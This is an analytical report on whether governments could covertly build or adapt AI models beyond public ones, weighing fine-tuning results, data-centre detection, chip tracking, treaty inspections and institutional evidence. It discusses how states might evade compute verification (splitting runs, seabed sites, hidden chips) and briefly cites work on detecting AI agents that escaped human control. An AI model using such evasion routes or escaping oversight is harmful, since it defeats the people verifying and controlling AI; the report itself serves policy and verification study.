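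The delay before a company releases a model doesn't directly measure how much better it is than public models. A company might spend seven months making a model safer and cheaper to run, and a competitor could release one just as good in the meantime. Buck also guesses that working inside an AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but that includes the value of learning about safety methods and how companies make decisions, as well as about unreleased models. He also already hears more rumours than most outsiders do.

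Forecasts differ on whether the gap will widen or narrow. The America First Policy Institute thinks it is probably widening, because companies now give a model to selected defenders before they release it to the public. Buck expects competition to narrow the gap in the near term, since a company can no longer keep a leading model to itself for seven months without losing its lead. He thinks the gap could widen again if one company's AI systems speed up its own research so much that it can keep its best model for internal use and still stay ahead of its competitors.

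AI researchers also disagree about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. Reasons for expecting release included the pressure to earn money from the models, leaks by staff and the industry's habit of boasting. Twenty interviews can't settle the question, but they show that secrecy at companies is a mainstream expectation in the field.

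The US government may itself know less about the best models than the companies' engineers do. The June 2026 executive order that created the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse also set up a voluntary scheme for the government to test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers give them to other trusted partners. According to the America First Policy Institute, the scheme covers only models that a developer plans to release outside the company. The institute also reports that the government cannot see what some leading developers are building, such as Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model. The institute wants the government to have more access, so it has a reason to stress this gap, but the order does confirm that officials rely on companies to show them new models.

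### Being ahead at one task

Most of the sceptics' case concerns general models. It is much weaker for a model that beats public models at a single job, such as finding software flaws, because fine-tuning an existing model takes only a small team and a modest number of chips. That makes such a project much closer to the cryptography precedents.

*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such training can add. Yang and colleagues created practice tasks from real software flaws in public databases. They had GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, attempt the tasks with written instructions on how experts analyse a flaw. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, another open-weight model, to imitate the successful attempts.

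They tested the resulting model, OpenAegis, on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has an hour to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A computer can check the answer, because the input must crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

| Open-weight model | Total weights | Flaws triggered |
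|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before fine-tuning | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis (Qwen 3.5 after fine-tuning) | 397 billion | 58.1% |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the model's score and put it ahead of two much larger models. Yang and colleagues used 256 chips. Even if those chips ran for a full month, they would use about 184,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $370,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Generating the practice attempts would add to that cost. A frontier training run costs over a thousand times as much. An intelligence agency could pay for the fine-tuning out of a routine budget and run it in an ordinary server room.

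The test doesn't show that OpenAegis is better than the best models at the work an agency would want done. All the models in the table have open weights, so the comparison leaves out closed ones such as Mythos. CyberGym also gives the model a description of each flaw in advance, while an agency looking for zero-days doesn't know where the flaws are. The software around the model accounted for some of the gain. When that software kept the full record of a long session instead of summarising it, OpenAegis scored 52.1%, barely more than Kimi.

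*Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned by its team of seven scored 63.24% on CyberGym. So a very small team can get near the top of this test, but the model still ranked only tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September 2026.

An earlier OpenAI experiment also suggests that it is hard to overtake the frontier cheaply. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on compute. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, as good at hacking contests as they could. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had an interest in finding gpt-oss safe because it was deciding whether to publish the model, but its researchers also had better tools than most attackers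 would.

This result may differ from Yang and colleagues' because the two teams started with different models. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which may have left less room for improvement, while Qwen started with a low score on CyberGym. The teams also used different tests and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the results.

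The starting model matters even after fine-tuning. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised one model's success rate by an average of 11.4 percentage points across three sets of hacking contests, but that the original model's strength still predicted success well. A small model may be enough for some narrower jobs. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* describes specialised models with only 4 to 20 billion weights that matched or beat various frontier models on cybersecurity tests.

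An agency that builds on open weights therefore starts behind the companies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills in October 2026. The average gap in general capability since January had been four months, by Epoch AI's measure. The agency has to close the cyber gap through fine-tuning before it can gain any lead, while the companies keep improving their own models.

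The agency may have a data advantage. Yang and colleagues had to build their practice tasks from flaws that were already public. An agency that keeps zero-days for its own operations could also build tasks from those, although it would first have to write the repairs that the automatic check needs. It also employs experienced hackers with unpublished methods, and it could train a model to imitate them. How much this would help is unknown, because any agency that has tried it would have strong reason to keep the results secret.

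A narrow lead would be most plausible if the agency combined such data with a company's closed weights, because it would then start from the frontier instead of six months behind. The reported adaptation of Mythos for the NSA could be an example. But the company that supplied the weights would know that a government version existed, even if it never learned how capable that version had become.

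## Whether the chips, power and buildings can be hidden

The sceptics' case depends on the claim that a state couldn't gather enough hardware for a frontier model without somebody noticing. Hardware is a sensible thing to look for because chips fill buildings, use electricity and give off heat, while data and algorithms fit on a disk. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) consider computing power a particularly effective point for governments to intervene in AI, compared with data and algorithms.

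Most research on detection comes from people designing treaties to limit AI, who want to know whether a country could cheat. A state could use many of the same methods to look for a rival's undisclosed model, and researchers or journalists could try some of them on their own government. But no such treaty is in force, so nobody can demand to inspect a foreign data centre.

### How big a training run is

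The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the run actually achieves, times the running time in seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, this gives:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

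Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest training run known in July 2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so this run would have been close to the public frontier at the time. The biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger.

The chips alone would draw about 70 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total at around 150 MW, including servers and network equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a round 1 kW per chip, which gives 100 MW. A middle figure of 1.3 kW per chip gives 130 MW. The table compares this run with a fairly generous fine-tuning run at the same efficiency.

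| | Frontier training run | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
| Duration | 100 days | 30 days |
| Operations | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Power | 130 MW | 1.3 MW |
| Data centres of similar size or larger | A fraction of the 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |

The data-centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It covers the whole world but probably misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves, and more sites have opened since. Even so, large sites are few enough that a well-staffed intelligence service could examine every known data centre above 10 MW individually, but it would struggle to do that for tens of thousands of smaller ones. Some fine-tuning runs need far less than 10 MW. The 256 chips that trained OpenAegis, the model for finding software flaws, would draw about a third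 of a megawatt.

### Satellite and infrared images

From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse with unusually heavy cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how cooling becomes a weaker clue as sites get smaller.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

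The best public test of whether data centres can be hidden comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise them in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that. Four misses are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives similar figures. It describes sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents as hard to hide, and sites of around 10,000 as ones that intelligence services could probably find.

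False alarms matter as much as misses, and they increase with the number of sites searched. A search method that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sites would produce about 13 false alarms among 1,325 large data centres, and analysts could check them all. It would produce 300 among 30,000 smaller data centres, and 10,000 among a million shops, hotels and offices with similar cooling equipment.

Infrared satellite images can help to show whether a finished data centre is running, because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A 130 MW site gives off about 130 MW of heat. But a hot building could also be something else, such as a smelter. The images are often coarse (each pixel is 100 metres across on the American satellite Landsat 8), and clouds can block the view. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but they record shapes, not temperatures.

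Photographs also can't show which model a data centre is training. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that researchers who map American data centres from public records and satellite images say even a perfect analysis of a site may leave people "in the dark about who uses it". They also expect to miss some obscure sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of compute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images alongside other methods, as an independent check on building permits and company announcements.

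### Electricity, network traffic and vibration

A utility's records can reveal a data centre by its pattern of power use, which satellite images don't show. The load is high and nearly flat, whereas an office uses much more power by day than at night. A 10 MW load of this kind is easy to find.

Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock, so constant electricity use doesn't prove that a site is running AI. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A 1 MW load could be a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and millions of ordinary customers use 100 kW. Utility records don't cover a site that generates its own power, and a foreign state would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to see the records.

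Power data is most useful when combined with images, because the two methods fail for different reasons. A plain warehouse attracts no attention in a photograph, and a steady 10 MW load is unremarkable in an industrial area, but a plain warehouse that draws a steady 10 MW is much harder to explain.

Intercepting network traffic is less promising. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights over cables inside the site, so little data needs to go in or out, and on an isolated classified network none would. Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans can work even when the machines are underground, but somebody has to place them nearby. They can confirm a suspicion about a particular place but are of little use for searching a country.

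### Counting chips instead of buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend focusing on the chips because they doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres. They argue that only a few companies make advanced chips and that inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the world's most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

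Their other reason is that a training run can be split across sites. Google has already trained models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of using 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000, and think a state could tolerate an extra cost of perhaps 30%. At 1.3 kW per chip, each site would draw 6.5 MW, below the size at which Clymer's program worked. Nobody has publicly shown that a frontier run works well when split this way, and the sites would need good connections between them. Even if it worked, 100,000 chips would still be missing from an accurate count.

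No public count is that accurate. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are counted only in a total for China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and it is ten times what the example run needs.

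Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. The same figures link only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, although the search covered only large facilities. A separate dataset from Epoch AI covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the processing power in the world's AI computing clusters in early 2025. It included 43% of Meta's compute, none of Apple's, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. These gaps mostly reflect what companies choose to publish and aren't evidence of secret projects, but they mean that an outsider can't find a hidden cluster by subtracting the known ones from the total.

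Sales and customs records can sometimes reveal discrepancies in where hardware went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes how journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Neither discrepancy shows who ended up with the hardware, and customs figures can also disagree because countries differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

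### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers nevertheless moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips there by the end of 2025 (the median estimate, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). That median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI's analysts reached the headline figure by combining two estimates. On the export side, they listed alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell and added an allowance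 for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling gets noticed. The analysts assumed between 10% and 80%, most likely about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators know about 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be a million at 10% and 125,000 at 80%. Other estimates are fairly close. For example, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000. But his estimate and Epoch AI's Chinese-side estimate both built on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

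The median would be enough for six runs of the size in the example, but nothing suggests that the chips are in one place. Dealers told reporters about customers who bought 200 or 300 at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. These sound like companies and laboratories buying what they need. The smuggling figures are not evidence of a secret state model, but they show that hundreds of thousands of chips can cross a border despite export controls, and that outside analysts can afterwards estimate the number only to within a factor of about five.

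A Chinese state project could also use chips that China made or bought legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply, including chips it rents abroad through cloud services, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The gap between the low and high figures is 30 times the size of the example run. An American agency wouldn't have to smuggle chips. Its suppliers would know about the order, but outsiders might see only another sale to an unnamed customer.

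### Inspections and monitored chips

Inspectors could answer much of this question if states let them in. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, which could start immediately, inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. In a high-tech version, each chip would confirm its location by answering messages from several servers around the world. Signals take time to travel, so a very quick answer shows that the chip is near the server that sent the message. The chip signs its answers with a secret key, and the method fails if somebody extracts the key. Most existing chips would need extra hardware or replacement.

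It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says a verification system should let one party confirm such facts about another without exposing the other's models or trade secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to do it:

- security features inside the chips that log what they run
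- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, so that inspectors can check declared work against it
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The study treats satellite images only as a supplement to these methods. It is a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, and it warns that a determined state could probably get round the first three methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

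Inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the chip time at a declared data centre with a million H100s to be sure that the example run wasn't hidden there. The run uses 240 million chip-hours, and the data centre supplies 2.4 billion in the same 100 days. The fine-tuning run uses 720,000 chip-hours, or 0.03% of that total. No proposed system would be likely to detect it, and Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

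None of this covers data centres that a state hasn't declared. For those, treaty proposals usually include challenge inspections, in which inspectors can ask to visit a suspicious site, but they first need a site to suspect. Baker and colleagues note that a state's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a sign of a violation. That would make sense under a treaty that both sides had signed. Without one, a refusal is almost no evidence of a hidden data centre, because intelligence agencies turn foreign visitors away from all their buildings, whatever is inside. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military sites because verification there would be much harder.

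Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They expect the first two to stay manageable even for small amounts of compute, because inspectors follow each chip individually, and the third to become impractical first. They conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding it, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

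### People who know

A secret data centre needs workers to pour the concrete, connect the power and replace broken chips, and any of them might talk. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work, since they have a long record in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues are more doubtful, and think success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

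Human sources are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. A 100,000-chip site needs builders, electricians, equipment suppliers and a permanent repair crew, most of whom wouldn't normally work for an intelligence service. A fine-tuning run on 1,000 chips could take place in an existing secure server room, with a small team who already have clearances and could go to prison for talking. Human sources can also explain what a building is for, which no sensor can do.

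### Data centres on the seabed

Companies have put small data centres under water to save on cooling, and treaty researchers have wondered whether a state could hide a large one there. Teague and colleagues examined whether a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run on the seabed and who would notice it.

Power and cooling turned out to be manageable, because undersea cables already carry far more electricity than the data centre would need and cold water is plentiful. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100,000-chip run would have one about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by cleaning or reconnecting a cable. Nobody can do that inside a sealed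 capsule 35 metres down, so the owner would need a lot of spare equipment.

A finished underwater site could be very hard to detect. At the depth of today's commercial capsules, its heat would usually warm the sea surface by less than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, though the warming could be larger in still water. Satellites can't see equipment at that depth. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the site's transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

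Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables, and satellites can track them. The capsules would have to come from shipyards able to build pressure hulls, which are large and well known, and repair ships would have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a seabed site is possible in principle but much less likely than one underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Their estimates are deliberately rough, and their noise estimate could be off by 15 decibels either way, but the conclusion depends mostly on maintenance and construction.

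### How much a covert project could keep

The most explicit model of a covert project is part of *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to move their chips into data centres that both can inspect and to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement estimates how much compute China could hold back if it tried to cheat.

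The estimate is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the cheating. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the version where China cheats, it has about 500,000.

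*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips because of customer records and the size of most data centres. The hidden 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is best read as close to a worst case. Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. This assumes that compute is the main driver of progress and that few new training methods leak to the project from outside. The scenario's creators regard the model as their best guess, and some of them disagreed about it.

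The range also depends heavily on good record-keeping that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI compute in 2025, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the range. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because dealers in China sell smuggled chips fairly openly and a government might locate many of them if it cooperated. But without the joint inspections the scenario assumes, a state could probably hide more than 1.4% from its rivals.

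### Which routes leave a footprint

A state that built its own site and trained a frontier model from scratch would have the most to hide: a building drawing 130 MW or more, 100,000 chips and hundreds of people. Foreign intelligence services would probably notice the building but might not know what it was for. Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would draw 7.4 GW, more than fifty times as much power, and would be too large to hide.

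If a company trained the model for the state in its own data centres, there might be no new building to find. The example run would occupy about 6% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 compute for 100 days. From outside, it would look like the company's ordinary work, as would work on models kept for internal use or on unannounced restricted models. The physical evidence therefore counts mainly against the existence of a separate state laboratory.

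Government versions of AI models leave almost no physical trace. A fine-tuning run that draws 1.3 MW could be in any of thousands of data centres, and running a finished model for a single agency may take even less power. This applies to the Pentagon's plan to train on classified data, fine-tuned open-weight models, and reported adaptations like the NSA's version of Mythos.

The first footprint will also shrink for any fixed level of skill. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, and those 3,700 chips would draw under 5 MW. By then the model would no longer be at the frontier, because companies would have used the same methods on far more chips, but it might be enough for a state that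 only needs to match today's best models at breaking into networks.

The absence of any public sighting is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of model than others. Suppose a separate frontier laboratory would have a 50% chance of becoming public knowledge, given that intelligence services often keep quiet about what they find. The absence of a sighting would then halve the odds that one exists. If the chance for a fine-tuning project were 2%, it would barely change the odds.

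## What the conduct of institutions can reveal

An agency can hide a small training run from satellites, but it still has to find staff, spend money and deal with suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten list intelligence work and monitoring of researchers' employment among the methods that could supplement a physical search. But almost every sign of this kind also appears around agencies that have no model of their own.

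### How far an indicator should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, provided the observer can estimate the likelihood ratio. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance that some agency has trained its own undisclosed frontier model. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The observer then sees an indicator that would turn up in 60% of agencies with such a model and 20% of agencies without one. The ratio of those two rates is 3, so the odds triple to 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14%.

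At these rates, five out of 100 agencies would have a model, and three of those five would show the indicator. Of the 95 without a model, 19 would also show it. So only three of the 22 agencies that show the indicator would have a model.

Three independent indicators with a ratio of 3 each multiply the odds by 27, which raises the estimate from 5% to 59%. They are independent if seeing one doesn't make the others more likely, both among agencies that have a model and among those that don't. Institutional indicators rarely meet this condition. Once an agency decides to buy AI chips, it will also request money, order cooling equipment and advertise for engineers, even if it only wants the chips to run a commercial model. If the second and third indicators largely repeat the first, they might have ratios of only 1.2 each. The combined ratio would be 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.32, which raises the estimate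 from 5% to 19%.

The starting estimate, or prior, matters as much as the indicators:

| Prior | One indicator (ratio 3) | Three overlapping (4.32) | Three independent (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 4% | 21% |
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 59% |
| 20% | 43% | 52% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 81% | 96% |

A missing indicator makes it less likely that an agency has a model. In the example, 40% of agencies with a model and 80% of those without one would not show the indicator, so its absence halves the odds and lowers a 5% estimate to 2.6%. An observer who records only the indicators that appear will become more and more suspicious of every agency.

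All these ratios are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without a list of agencies known to have secret models. The rule is still useful because observers who apply it must ask how often they would see the same evidence if the agency had no such model, and must specify which kind of model they mean. A job advertisement for a fine-tuning specialist is decent evidence that an agency adapts models, but almost no evidence that it has trained a frontier model from scratch.

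### Researchers who go quiet

A state that wanted to train a frontier model would need some of the people who know how. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. An intelligence service could follow many in a group that small by name, through papers, conference programmes and employment records.

Researchers often stop publishing for ordinary reasons. They join start-ups, move into management, or take jobs at companies that keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers and 5% stop publishing each year. A secret laboratory that recruited 50 would raise the number from 500 to 550, which could easily pass for a slightly unusual year. It would be more suspicious if 50 specialists in keeping very large training runs stable all stopped publishing within a few months and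 none turned up at a company.

Professional investigators are careful with this kind of evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) asked investigators who work with publicly available information how to detect AI agents that have escaped human control. They increasingly regard the lack of an ordinary online history as meaningful, but several said it should only prompt a closer look because AI can help people fake such a history. A state could similarly make its researchers' work look ordinary by assigning them to a public robotics project and having them publish a routine paper now and then.

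The method is close to useless for smaller projects. A team of seven produced Feyospace-v1, and an intelligence agency could probably find seven people among staff who have never published anything. Larger projects may also come to need fewer people, since Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research.

### Jobs, purchases and budgets

Job advertisements are more informative when they describe the work. An agency that buys its models needs people to install them on classified networks, connect them to its files and test them. If it trained its own from scratch, it would also need specialists in pretraining. An advertisement for them would be strong evidence of such training, but the agency could leave the hiring to a contractor that advertises only for a "machine learning engineer" with a security clearance.

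A rise in the number of AI researchers with clearances is also ambiguous, because companies need cleared staff to support their models on government networks, as Anthropic reportedly did at the NSA. Procurement notices are more specific because they name a product, but a notice for a commercial model is weak evidence against a government-built one, since an agency with a better model of its own would have less need to buy one.

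Large budgets attract the most suspicion. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for American spy agencies. Someone who knew only the amount could easily have taken it for a secret training programme. On the rough assumption that a finished data centre costs $40,000 per H100-equivalent, $9 billion would pay for 225,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the example frontier run needs.

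The article's sources, unnamed current and former officials, gave a more mundane explanation. They said the agencies hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years, and their classified cloud networks, most of them run by Amazon Web Services, didn't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The shortage had made it harder for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. Even if the money came at once, the new data centres would take a long time to build.

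This is fairly good evidence that those agencies had no frontier model of their own in May 2026, because an agency that struggles to run a company's newest model is unlikely to have trained a better one. However, the officials had a reason to stress the shortage, since Congress still had to approve the money. A secret project could also have caused the shortage by using up the chips, but years of underinvestment explain it without any secrecy. The evidence will weaken once the agencies have the new chips, because they could use them to train a model as well as to run the ones they buy.

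### Sudden urgency and unexplained patches

Officials who learn of an alarming secret capability may start acting urgently before they can say why. Officials often acted urgently in 2026, but most of that urgency had a public cause. For example, The Decoder traces the creation of the joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA to publicly known company models. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force a necessity. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could speed up cyberattacks, Defense One reported. Urgency would be a better indicator of a secret capability in weeks when no company had announced anything, but such weeks are now rare.

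Unexplained patches are a more specific sign. An agency with a secret model might find a dangerous flaw, tell the software's maker and order government offices to install the fix, all without explaining how it knew. Something similar happened in 2017, when Microsoft postponed its February updates and then, in March, fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue without crediting anyone for finding it. People who suspected that an intelligence agency was involved were right, but the NSA was hiding the loss of an exploit, not an AI model.

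An urgent patch can also follow a tip from an allied government, an attack that investigators are still watching, or a report from a researcher who wants to stay anonymous. Restricted models are now another possible source of such patches. Most of the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview were never named, so an unexplained run of fixes may well come from one of them.

### Indifference to losing a supplier

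A state with a model as good as its supplier's could do without that supplier. The Pentagon seemed to be acting like such a state when it tried to exclude Anthropic, and an observer might have concluded that it had a better model in reserve.

That would have been a mistake, because the NSA was using Mythos at the time, as The Decoder reported in *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised this to get round the chip shortage, because Mythos can also run on older chips. The Pentagon's apparent indifference was its position in a fight over contract terms, and other parts of the government didn't share it.

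A better indicator would be an agency's work continuing at the same speed after it lost its supplier and before it had a replacement. Outsiders can seldom see this, but they can more easily see signs that the loss caused problems, such as exemptions, emergency purchases and complaints from staff.

### What the NSA's wish for every model suggests

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry conference, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. His remark does not prove that the agency lacks equally good models of its own, though it may suggest so.

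The statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the NSA would want the models even if it had an excellent one of its own. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough for the government's voluntary testing scheme. A related directive required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to buy from several suppliers. The NSA would also still need to know what everyone else could soon use against American networks.

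Suppose the NSA would make such a request with 95% probability if it had no frontier model, and with 75% probability if it had one. The likelihood ratio for its having one is then 75/95, or about 0.8. An observer who thought there was a 5% chance that the NSA had a frontier model should lower that to 4% after seeing the request.

The NSA's reliance on Mythos and its lack of chips for the newest ChatGPT are better evidence. As late as September 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted the agency's cybersecurity chief describing faster analysis as something still to come. An agency that relies on bought models would produce all of these facts, so their likelihood ratios should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Together they still make a secret NSA frontier model look considerably less likely than Kosiba's remark does alone.

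Kosiba's remarks are not evidence against a government version or a small specialised model. He said the NSA had used AI in various forms for decades, but didn't say whether any developer had given it an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on the agency's own network, or receiving a model only to test it. The NSA could adapt models more easily if it had its own copies, so the request for access slightly raises the probability of a government version.

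### Leaks and whistleblowers

Scher lists eight ways to find or prevent covert projects and gives whistleblowers the highest priority. He suggests rewarding them, citing the American financial regulator's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Legal protection also affects whether people come forward, and it differs a lot between countries and employers.

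The more people a secret project would need, the stronger the evidence that it doesn't exist if nobody has revealed it. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance a year of revealing the project, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance of at least one disclosure is 78% for a laboratory of 500 people and 2% for a team of seven. Silence is therefore real evidence that there is no such laboratory, but almost none that there is no such team. Disclosures also don't always reach the public. The Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people, and Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years before most Americans learned of it, when the first bomb fell on Japan.

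When somebody does come forward, the likelihood ratio depends on how often people would make the same claim if it were false. Some sources misunderstand what they heard, as a US official says Senator Warner did after his briefing on Mythos. Others want money or attention, or work for a foreign service. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, warns in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI makes this problem worse, because an informant can give a language model some names, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get back plausible intelligence to sell. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require the help of an intelligence service, but now anyone can make them.

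Mulligan also sees reasons to expect more genuine sources. Many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it, and some care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. The officers who meet these sources may not recognise valuable technical information, so he wants all case officers to get basic training in AI.

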